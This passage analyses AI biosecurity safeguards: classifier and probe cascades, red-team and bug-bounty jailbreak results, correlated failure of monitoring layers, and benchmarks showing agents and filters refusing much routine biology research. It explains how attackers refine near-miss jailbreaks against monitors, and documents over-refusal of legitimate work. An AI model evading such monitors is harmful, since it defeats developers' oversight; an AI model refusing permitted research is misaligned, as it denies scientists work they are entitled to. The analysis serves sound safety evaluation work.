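Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged logit, $y$ is the label of the exchange, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same penalty for a wrong score as before. The constant $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, and the researchers set it to 1. With this setting, a position with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one averaging −3.

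With these weights, the probe receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply. In a harmless reply, a confident false alarm takes up nearly all the weight, so the penalty is large. The older output classifier's penalty on its highest score had the same purpose.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming. It caught more attacks than the old first-stage classifier and nearly as many as the second-stage one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often. This would be a serious flaw if the probe blocked requests itself, but it is tolerable because a flag only triggers a second check.

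In the final design, the probe screens everything and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku-based exchange classifier. The system then combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined logit is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. A strongly negative score from the second classifier can therefore cancel out a moderately positive score from the probe.

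With $c_1$ close to zero, the formula gives an overhead of 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. The researchers measured the same eightfold reduction.

| Design | Computing cost (separate input and output classifiers = 100) | Share of traffic escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | No second stage |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | No second stage |
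| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the original system added 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model, and that the new one would add roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher if the same classifier guarded a cheaper model or if more of the traffic were about biology. Still, at around 1%, cost is no longer much of a reason for a developer to leave the classifiers off.

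### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also checks content in two stages. The first is a fast classifier that determines only whether the content is related to biology, as Cunningham and colleagues explain. A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, then judges whether the biology is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage, by contrast, looks for signs of an attack.

In OpenAI's design, the flu question and a request for a weapon should both reach the second stage, a reasoning model, because both are obviously about biology. The first stage doesn't have to separate legitimate research from misuse, so OpenAI could presumably change what counts as misuse without retraining that stage. But if an attacker hides the topic completely, the request never reaches the reasoning model.

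The overhead depends heavily on who uses the system. Among the general public, biology is probably a small share of conversations, so $f$ stays low. A company that makes vaccines might send 90% of its traffic to the second stage. With the invented figures from before, the overhead would then be 19%, almost as much as running the second-stage classifier on everything.

OpenAI used a reasoning model as a monitor before it adopted this arrangement for GPT-5. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* describes a monitor for o3 and o4-mini that looked for prompts about dangerous materials and instructed the models to withhold advice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's overall approach to safety as similar to that for earlier models in the series, so the two-stage monitor was probably still in use then.

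The key measure of a two-stage monitor is its recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches. OpenAI's 2025 account of its biology safeguards doesn't report recall for either stage. Outsiders need both figures to work out what share the monitor misses, because the reasoning model in the second stage can only catch exchanges that the first stage passes to it.

### When layers fail together

Developers call this arrangement "defence in depth". The idea is that an attacker has to beat every layer. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. For example, if refusal training fails against 10% of attacks and the classifiers miss 5%, only 0.5% of attacks get past both.

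Independence is a strong assumption, though. The general rule is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{refusal fails}) \times P(\text{classifiers fail} \mid \text{refusal fails})$$

where the last term is the chance that the classifiers fail against an attack that has already beaten the refusal training. If that chance is 50% instead of 5%, then 5% of attacks get past both layers, ten times as many as before. The classifiers alone would have let through the same 5%, so the refusal training is adding nothing.

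Attackers make the layers more likely to fail together, because they keep the attacks that almost worked and adjust them until they get past every layer at once. A request disguised as ordinary science may fool the model and the classifiers for the same reason.

Shared training causes a related problem. Anthropic's probe learned from labels produced by another constitutional classifier, and the external classifiers learned from the same collection of synthetic examples. If the constitution lists a dangerous topic as permitted, all of these classifiers will probably let it through.

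There is some evidence that probes help here. Cunningham and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked the recorded attacks and found that the probe agreed less with the Haiku-based classifier than another external classifier did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, even though the second pair costs more to run. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used to report the result, which inflates it slightly, but weighting the two equally worked almost as well.

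This shows that the probe makes somewhat different mistakes on old attacks, but not how different those mistakes would be once attackers had practised against both. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but recorded attacks can't test it properly because nobody designed them to fool the probe.

Review of stored conversations is probably more independent than any of these, because it can cover a whole series of requests and use tools that didn't exist at the time of the attack. But it is only possible if the system kept a record.

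### The same model with the classifiers off

An operator can switch off any of these classifiers without changing the model they guard. This is true even of the probe, which works only with the activations it was trained on, because the model doesn't use the probe's score when it writes a reply.

Refusal training and the removal of dangerous material from training data both affect the model's weights. Data removal aims to leave the model with less dangerous knowledge to reveal in any configuration. A thief who copied the weights would get the effects of both methods but not the classifiers, which are separate from the weights. This is one reason Anthropic introduced stronger security for its weights alongside its classifiers.

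Anthropic's pairs of Fable and Mythos models depend on this separation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two models have identical weights, like their successors. The public product therefore differs from the restricted one in how Anthropic sets up the system around the model.

These versions are easy to confuse, even in Anthropic's own wording. The system card's summary describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but the section on testing describes it as having none. Perhaps the testers used a less protected configuration than customers get. The helpful-only version is separate, and outside testers may receive a model with its harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

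An operator can also separate what a classifier does from what it records. Anthropic did this when it tested the final version of its new system. For a month from December 2025, the classifiers scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in what engineers call a shadow deployment, which means that the scores had no effect on what users saw. Blocking and logging are in effect two switches, with four possible settings:

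| Blocking | Logging of flags | What happens when a classifier flags an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | The system stops the exchange, and reviewers can follow it up |
| Off | On | The user gets the reply, but reviewers can find it later |
| On | Off | The system stops the exchange, but nobody notices if the same person tries fifty more times |
| Off | Off | The user gets the reply, and no flag reaches a reviewer |

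Anthropic exempts trusted users from blocking but continues to monitor them, which is similar to the second row. The last row describes what happened on its contractor platforms, where one flag meant for internal use turned off both blocking and monitoring, according to The Next Web. The raw conversations can still be available in that case, but someone has to suspect a problem before going back to read them.

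Because these settings are outside the model, a person can also get the wrong ones by mistake. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections than it intended.

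## How many attacks are stopped and how much legitimate biology is blocked

A stricter blocking threshold misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, as the flu example showed. A classifier that blocked everything would stop every attack, so a claim about attacks stopped means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

Developers pay people to attack the system to find what the classifiers miss. They usually estimate false alarms by counting refusals in ordinary traffic, but few people in that traffic ask about biology, so the count is a poor measure of how often the classifiers block working biologists. The best evidence on that comes from outside the AI companies.

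### What counts as a successful attack

Most tests count universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get harmful answers to nearly all the questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues chose this measure because they think a novice would need the model's help with the great majority of the many steps in making a weapon. The answers would have to be detailed, and also reliably correct, because a novice can't check them. A universal jailbreak would get all of this from the model, in effect removing its safeguards.

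Jailbreaks often produce replies that are on topic but vague, so the researchers also needed a threshold for counting a reply as harmful. They had a language model list the details that a useful answer to each question would contain, and a grader counted how many of them each reply included. In most of the tests, a reply counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of these details as an answer from a model without safeguards.

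This standard is workable, but it is based on the number of details in a reply, not on whether anyone could use them. A reply with half the details might be useless in a laboratory because it lacks the one that matters, and a reply that includes that detail can still fail the test.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (programs that pay outsiders to find flaws). Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Over two months they tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic's central estimate from usage logs was that they spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It usually cites the low end of that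 range, as "over 3,000 hours".

Nobody got all ten answers at half the detail of an unrestricted model. When the answers had to be about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, nobody got more than six. The participants did extract some harmful information, though, and the prototype resisted them partly because it refused too much. It blocked so many harmless requests that, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, it might not have been practical to deploy. The test shows that a very strict classifier can withstand a couple of hundred motivated people for two months, but not that a usable one can.

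The results for the updated version, trained on the chemical-weapons rules, are more informative because the researchers measured both successful attacks and refusals. They automatically generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, including many of the attacks that work best on current models. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough that chance could explain it.

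The test's weakness is that it used a fixed list of prompts, whereas a person who is blocked changes the attack and tries again. The 4.4% is best read as the share of existing attacks that still worked, and a determined attacker's chance of eventual success is probably higher.

The public challenge of February 2025 again tested the system against adaptive attackers. For a week, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and on the third day it added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. It counted 339 serious participants, meaning people who passed at least one question. Together they spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the system.

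No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline because it required feeding the model parts of the answer. The other two used methods that did not meet Anthropic's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Sharma and colleagues point out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have investigated people who kept setting them off. Both points are fair, but the number of people probably mattered too. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration, and a public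 product has far more users.

### The 2026 system

By 2026, Anthropic had moved from separate input and output classifiers to the cascade that starts with a linear probe. Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack each design using eight target questions about the same four kinds of weapon. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it draws out answers with at least half the detail the unguarded model gives on more than five of the eight questions. The last two columns of the table show attacks that passed all eight questions and the share of real traffic each system refused.

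| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Passed all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

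Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours in total on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Against the oldest design, the four attacks that succeeded on all eight questions took an average of 27 hours each. The only such attack against the single-exchange classifier took 100 hours.

The final system has the lowest rate of the four, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the design before it, that many attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none almost half the time. If it were no better than the oldest design, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. The newer systems are probably stronger than the oldest, but the data can't show whether the final system is stronger than the one before it. The comparison is also a little uneven,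 because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

Most of the fall in false alarms happened before the probe was added. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the separate classifiers in their own comparison had already reached 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one. The clear benefit of the probe was lower compute use.

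### Jailbreaks found by experts and bug bounties

The table shows zero universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade because nobody in the bounty programme found one in 569,000 attempts. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but do not specify who succeeded. They report no comparable result, good or bad, for the final system, so until they do, it seems safer to assume that the same experts could break it too.

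Government testers also have an advantage over ordinary attackers. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company gave them direct access to the classifiers' scores. An outsider learns only that an attempt was blocked, while someone who can see the score also learns whether it nearly worked and can improve it. This makes the test harder for the classifiers, so a break by these teams doesn't imply that a criminal could do the same as quickly.

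Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes its ongoing bounty, which sets hackers eight harmful questions about biology and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. The programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. The bounty and outside red-teaming both produced jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse.

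Anthropic had predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten, but it knew of none since May 2025. Contractors who search criminal forums hadn't found any either, though Anthropic concedes that they may not have got into the right places. Fixing jailbreaks took longer than the company had hoped. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or how long each stayed open. The duration matters a good deal because a secret jailbreak that worked for two months, rather than two days, could last for much of a weapons project.

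According to the February report, Anthropic had "de-emphasized" the slower review of stored conversations described earlier because the results hadn't been actionable enough. That review was one of the few ways to estimate how many attacks get past the real-time classifiers in normal use. With less of it, the company depends more on what hackers choose to report.

Claimed jailbreaks need checking too. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs reports that the company also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product.

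Tests of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking followed a pattern similar to the tests for biology. A private bounty drew 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The UK AI Security Institute then tested the launch version and developed a jailbreak. The cyber safeguards are a different system with different rules, so this isn't evidence about the biology classifier itself, but it is another reason to give less weight to a bounty that finds no jailbreaks than to a specialist team that finds none.

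### If one answer is enough

All of these tests rest on the assumption that an attacker needs many answers. Someone who has been stuck for weeks on a failing experiment might need to know only why it fails. An attack that worked on that one question would be a great help to them, but it would not appear in Cunningham and colleagues' results, which only include attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions.

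In the public challenge, the system looked much more secure when measured by universal jailbreaks than by how many people got at least one detailed answer. Anthropic recognised one universal jailbreak, but 339 people got a detailed answer. That is only 2.4% of everyone who tried, and the first question may have been easier than the rest.

A simple calculation shows why the two measures can differ. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting a useful answer and that attempts are independent. Someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one useful answer. Someone who needs answers to ten different questions and tries each 20 times has about a 1% chance of getting them all. A universal jailbreak is dangerous because the attempts are no longer independent. Once it works for the first question, it will probably work for the other nine.

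Anthropic responds that attacks which work only briefly or degrade the model wouldn't be much use, because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, in line with the expert advice described earlier. It is unsure whether someone could get a complete plan in one session and then carry it out alone. Even if short exchanges turned out to help a lot, the company argues, its classifiers would still reduce the risk, because they also try to block single questions and because many jailbreaks make the answers worse. But it says it would be less confident in that case.

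This reply is convincing for novices, because one good answer would probably not have been enough for most participants in the laboratory trial described earlier to succeed. It is much weaker for the expert teams in Anthropic's CB-2 scenario, for whom a single answer could remove the last obstacle. Anthropic's argument was about known weapons, and none of it applies to novel ones. The company could partly settle the matter by publishing how many attacks obtained answers to between one and five of the eight questions. It presumably has the figures, since its grader marks each question separately.

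### What Anthropic has found in use

Red-team results can't show how often real users get past the classifiers. The closest thing to evidence from real use is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five biology cases. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

The classifier clearly worked as intended in only one case. In May 2026 it blocked a request for help with a grant application for work that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.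 The platform later used other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. The virus project also continued, and Claude edited some of its research documents.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The messages all went to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, older or smaller models that Anthropic runs with lighter safeguards. Anthropic concludes that the classifiers on its stronger models had forced the researcher onto weaker ones, which gave mostly clerical help. That is plausible, but Anthropic describes no blocked attempts on the stronger models, so the researcher may have chosen the weaker ones for another reason.

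The classifiers let the other three cases through, which was correct under Anthropic's rules. In one, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, including the experimental design, in about an hour for a project on the group of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier didn't block it because the project's stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. The last two cases involved the computer-aided design of venoms and toxins, mostly described as work on medicines. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts working on new molecules.

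A more accurate classifier would not have changed those three outcomes. A broader rule might have, but it would also have blocked research on painkillers. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and argues that in such areas it needs to know who the user is, which is why it exempts vetted scientists.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable dual-use potential. Neither this count nor the five cases can be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar projects Anthropic missed.

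### Why most blocks fall on innocent users

Even a very accurate classifier will block mostly innocent people if attackers are rare enough. In a hypothetical case, a developer handles 10 million exchanges, of which one in a million is malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones would flag about 5,000 harmless exchanges and 9 or 10 malicious ones.

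Ten of the exchanges are malicious, and the classifier catches 9.5 of them on average. It also blocks 0.05% of the other 9,999,990, which is about 5,000. The share of blocks that are correct is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{blocked}) = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + a\,(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the share of malicious exchanges that the classifier catches, $b$ is the share of all exchanges that are malicious, and $a$ is the false alarm rate. With these numbers the answer is 0.19%, or about one block in 527.

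Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If a lower threshold raised the catch rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to 0.5%, the classifier would catch 0.4 more malicious exchanges on average and block 45,000 more harmless ones. For half of all blocks to be correct at the original catch rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in a million.

The classifier might still be worth using even with 5,000 false alarms, because a false alarm may take only a few minutes of someone's time, while a missed attack could in the worst case contribute to a catastrophe. But with so many false alarms, a developer can't treat a single block as evidence of bad intent. If it banned everyone after one block, it would ban hundreds of innocent users for each guilty one. Repeated blocks on one account are better evidence, although a virologist may also be blocked repeatedly.

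False alarms are also unevenly distributed among users. An overall rate of 0.05% includes people who want recipes or help with a spreadsheet and will probably never trigger the biology classifier. If 1% of exchanges concern biology and all the false alarms occur in those, the false alarm rate for biology is 5%. A biologist who asks 20 biology questions a day would be blocked once a day on average.

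### Tests on biologists' own work

The most direct measurement of this burden is BiosecBench-Refusal, a set of 107 tasks written by 14 specialists. LatchBio, a company that sells data-analysis software to biologists, introduces it in *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*. Sixty-one of the tasks are routine analyses adapted from published research. The other 46 are red-team tasks, fictional projects that look like normal research but conceal a hazard. LatchBio gave the tasks to AI agents in 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps.

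Depending on the configuration, the agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks, and the gap widened as the tasks required higher levels of laboratory containment, at least up to the third of the four levels.

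In most configurations, most refusals came from the developer's servers and not from the model's own reply. With GPT-5.5, for example, the servers blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. This suggests that classifiers or similar filters block biologists more often than refusal training does.

These rates are far above the 0.05% that Anthropic measured in general traffic. Part of the difference is that an agent may need many exchanges to finish one task, and a block on any of them can end it. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a task with 20 independent exchanges has a 64% chance of being blocked at least once.

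LatchBio believes the filters respond to surface wording. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91, as one would expect if the same vocabulary triggered both kinds of refusal. The explanation is reasonable, but the benchmark's design exaggerates the effect. The red-team tasks avoided obvious warning terms, while the routine tasks were full of words such as "pathogen". A real attacker might be less careful to avoid such terms. The results therefore show that disguised hazards often get through, but not that the filters generally block honest research more readily than threats.

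Developers may have intended some of the refusals of routine tasks. Anthropic deliberately blocks its most capable public models from helping with dual-use research, which can include published work on dangerous pathogens. Intended and mistaken refusals both delay the scientist, but better training can reduce only the mistaken ones. Unblocking the rest would require the developer to change its rules.

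LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether someone should accept each task, rather than do it. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok then correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, up from 13%. The improvement is small, and the filters blocked so many requests that they left few judgements by the agents themselves.

The company and its project partner, American Wetware, both have a commercial interest in the result, since their customers would benefit from models that refuse less biology. The working scientist quoted in the post is Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who describes his daily experience with frontier AI in May 2026 as "one of frustration". One project partner's complaint is weak evidence of what scientists in general think, but it is consistent with the refusals of medical questions that Okonkwo and colleagues recorded, and with OpenAI's admission that its safeguards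 cause friction for researchers. Customers of the covert platform in Anthropic's first case also disliked the blocks, which is why its developer built a way around them.

### Classifiers that anyone can download

BiosecBench-Refusal can't test Anthropic's or OpenAI's classifiers separately, because an outsider can see only that some part of the system blocked a request. LatchBio therefore tested six openly available classifiers on their own, using 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones, and reported the results in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. It ran each classifier three times on every task and counted the majority result.

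The best of the six, Meta's Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the red-team tasks but refused 55% of the routine ones. It judged about 58% of all the tasks correctly. A program that accepted everything without reading it would have scored 55%, since 40 of the 73 tasks were harmless. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier made the opposite trade, accepting 88% of the routine work and catching 9% of the threats. (LatchBio gives it an overall score of roughly 28%, but those two rates imply about 52%, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

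Llama Guard 4 also often flagged threats for the wrong reason. It applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research, including vaccine work, and only three times to actual threats. It caught most of the threats under its category for computer code abuse, apparently because the tasks contained scripts or sequence files.

The results for Shieldstral, a classifier from the French company Mistral, show the limits of adjusting a threshold. Shieldstral gives each request a score, and the user sets the threshold above which requests are blocked. The routine tasks scored 0.072 on average, higher than the threats' average of 0.005. A randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Lowering the threshold therefore blocks legitimate research faster than it blocks threats. At the strictest setting that LatchBio reports,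 Shieldstral caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the routine work.

LatchBio's test doesn't fully support the title of its post. Most of the six classifiers it tested were built for general safety, and only two received a written biosecurity policy to apply. They were also given only the requests, while an exchange classifier is given the replies too. Anthropic and OpenAI train or instruct their systems specifically for biology, and those systems may do much better. To test them, LatchBio would need either the classifiers' scores or a version of the model with the classifiers off, which only the developers can provide.

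## Why testers need models without the filters

A blocking classifier is meant to keep users from seeing what the model would have written, but this also makes it harder for testers to measure how dangerous the model is. Developers therefore give some testers unfiltered access. They also use unfiltered models to build the classifiers, and sometimes for work unrelated to weapons. Some of these tasks require a helpful-only model, others only require the classifiers to be off, and a few can be done with every safeguard on.

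### How refusals distort a capability score

Developers decide how strongly to protect a model partly by measuring what it can do. If they measured it with the protections on, a well-protected model would score low and so appear to need little protection.

Suppose a developer plans to add stronger classifiers to any model that scores at least 65% on a test of 100 biology questions. Sixty of the questions are about general laboratory methods, and 40 are closer to weapons work. The helpful-only version gets 68 right. The refusal-trained version has the same knowledge but declines to answer 30 of the 40 sensitive questions.

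| Version and scoring | General questions right | Sensitive questions right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 36 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 68% |
| Refusal-trained, refusals counted as wrong | 36 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 44% |
| Refusal-trained, refusals left out | 36 of 60 | 8 of 10 | 63% |

A developer who tested only the refusal-trained version would decide against the stronger classifiers. Anyone who then found a jailbreak could use a model that scores 68%, with less protection than the developer's own policy required.

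Leaving out the refusals still gives a misleading score. In this example the model is better at the sensitive questions, and most of those have been dropped, so the score understates its ability. If it were worse at them, the same method would make it look too capable. The developer could report the sensitive questions separately, but eight right out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%.

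Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) encountered missing answers of this kind in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. They gave an openly available model 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats and used jailbreaks to reduce its refusals. It still declined about 8.1% of the prompts, leaving the expert raters with no answers to rate for those. The missing answers were few but probably not random, since the model had tended to hesitate over prompts that related too directly to weapons.

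A classifier can distort the result even more. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, so a biology test run through the public product would have measured little except the classifier.

Turning off the classifiers isn't enough for a capability test, because the refusal training remains. Testers need a helpful-only model, and even that can withhold help. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained versions of the model, as well as the final version and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. The check is worth doing, but an open refusal is much easier to spot than an answer with one wrong step, especially if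 the grader is another language model.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results for both versions of a model on the same test, though the test covers influence campaigns rather than biology. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously, while the fully trained model refused. The refusals alone would not have shown whether the model could run one.

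### OpenAI's 2024 study

An early uplift trial shows how much the results depend on which version of the model participants use. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks around different biological agents and processes, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. The expert graders didn't know who had used GPT-4.

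The students used the standard GPT-4. Only the biologists got a research-only version that answered risky questions without refusing, which developers would now call a helpful-only model. OpenAI had them work under supervision at a secure site. Few of the biologists used language models regularly, but with this version they didn't need to know any jailbreaks.

GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI notes that the result for total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. The company also points out that standard statistical methods guard mainly against false alarms, while in a test for danger, missing a real effect may do far more harm.

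The biologists benefited more than three times as much as the students, but removing the refusals may not be the only reason. The biologists also had different training and asked more detailed questions, which might have got them more out of either version. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have needed to give some biologists the standard model or some students the research-only one. The second option would have given more people access to a model without refusals.

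Refusals did affect the students. A keyword search found them in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. A count by GPT-4 itself showed a smaller gap, with a refusal or technical error affecting 28 student responses and 17 biologist responses. OpenAI also noted that students spent "a non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around the safeguards, so their scores partly reflect how good they were at jailbreaking.

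Whether that is a flaw depends on the trial's purpose. A company that wants to know how much its public product helps a novice should test that product, refusals included. If it wants to know how much protection the model needs, it has to find out what happens when the protection fails, so participants need a helpful-only version.

A helpful-only model may differ from the public one in more than its refusals. The research-only GPT-4 wrote longer lists (18 items rather than 10 in one example), gave more statistics and cited more sources, some of them invented. Longer answers can score higher for completeness without being more useful, so a trial with such a model could somewhat overstate what an attacker would gain by jailbreaking the public one.

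### Building and testing the safeguards

Training a classifier requires a helpful-only model to write the harmful examples, as in the method Sharma and colleagues described, but few people need access to that model. A few engineers can run a program that sends the prompts and stores the replies. Anyone who labels or checks the examples needs to read them but doesn't need to query the model.

Red-teaming needs an unfiltered model as a baseline. Anthropic judges a jailbreak by how much detail it extracts compared with an undefended model, so someone has to put the same questions to a version without safeguards. But they can do this once and store the answers. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants attacked only the guarded model and got feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough. A specialist measuring how much a new jailbreak damages the model's answers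 has a better case for direct access, because they need to compare the two versions on new questions.

Developers also need to test each safeguard separately. Suppose 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed against a deployed system. The refusal training may have stopped 900 and the classifiers 95 of the remaining 100, or the refusal training may have stopped 990 and the classifiers only 5 of the remaining 10. In the second case, the classifiers miss half of the attacks that get past the refusal training, so a new jailbreak that reliably defeated the refusals might succeed half the time instead of one time in twenty.

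To tell these cases apart, the developer can run the attacks with the classifiers off, see which ones beat the refusal training, and run those again with the classifiers on. This requires classifier-exempt access. The developer can test the classifiers harder by putting a helpful-only model behind them. It will answer harmful requests that the ordinary model would refuse, so the output classifier will have more harmful replies to stop.

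The final test has to run with all the model's defences on, because its purpose is to find out whether an attacker could get past them. In 2025 OpenAI described hiring red-teamers to get past all its defences at once, as a determined and well-resourced attacker would. Most of the red-teamers couldn't judge whether an answer about biology was harmful, and most biologists didn't know how to exploit a model, so OpenAI put them in teams together for the most sophisticated tests.

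### Where less access would do

Harmless stand-in tasks make a trial safer, because participants don't learn how to make anything dangerous. Hong and colleagues used them in their laboratory trial, and OpenAI has invested in similar studies. But a trial with harmless tasks still needs an exemption that turns the classifiers off, because growing a harmless virus involves much the same vocabulary as growing a dangerous one, and Fable 5 still routes virology questions to another model. The trial can probably keep the refusal training, since harmless tasks are unlikely to trigger refusals.

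Tests with stand-ins may also mismeasure what a model knows about the real agent. Ackerman and colleagues point out that there is less public information about laboratory work with dangerous, controlled pathogens than with common bacteria, but a good deal about those pathogens' history as weapons. A model trained on that material could be better or worse with the real agent than with the stand-in. This is a good objection to knowledge tests that use only harmless organisms. It is weaker for laboratory trials, where much of the difficulty is in handling equipment and noticing mistakes.

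A few specialists can learn a lot about what a model knows. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing the company's model. They had something close to today's classifier-exempt access. They used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, but they had to learn to jailbreak the model, so its refusal training was evidently still in place. The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, and Anthropic found that filters made it harder to extract the chain of such answers that an attacker would need.

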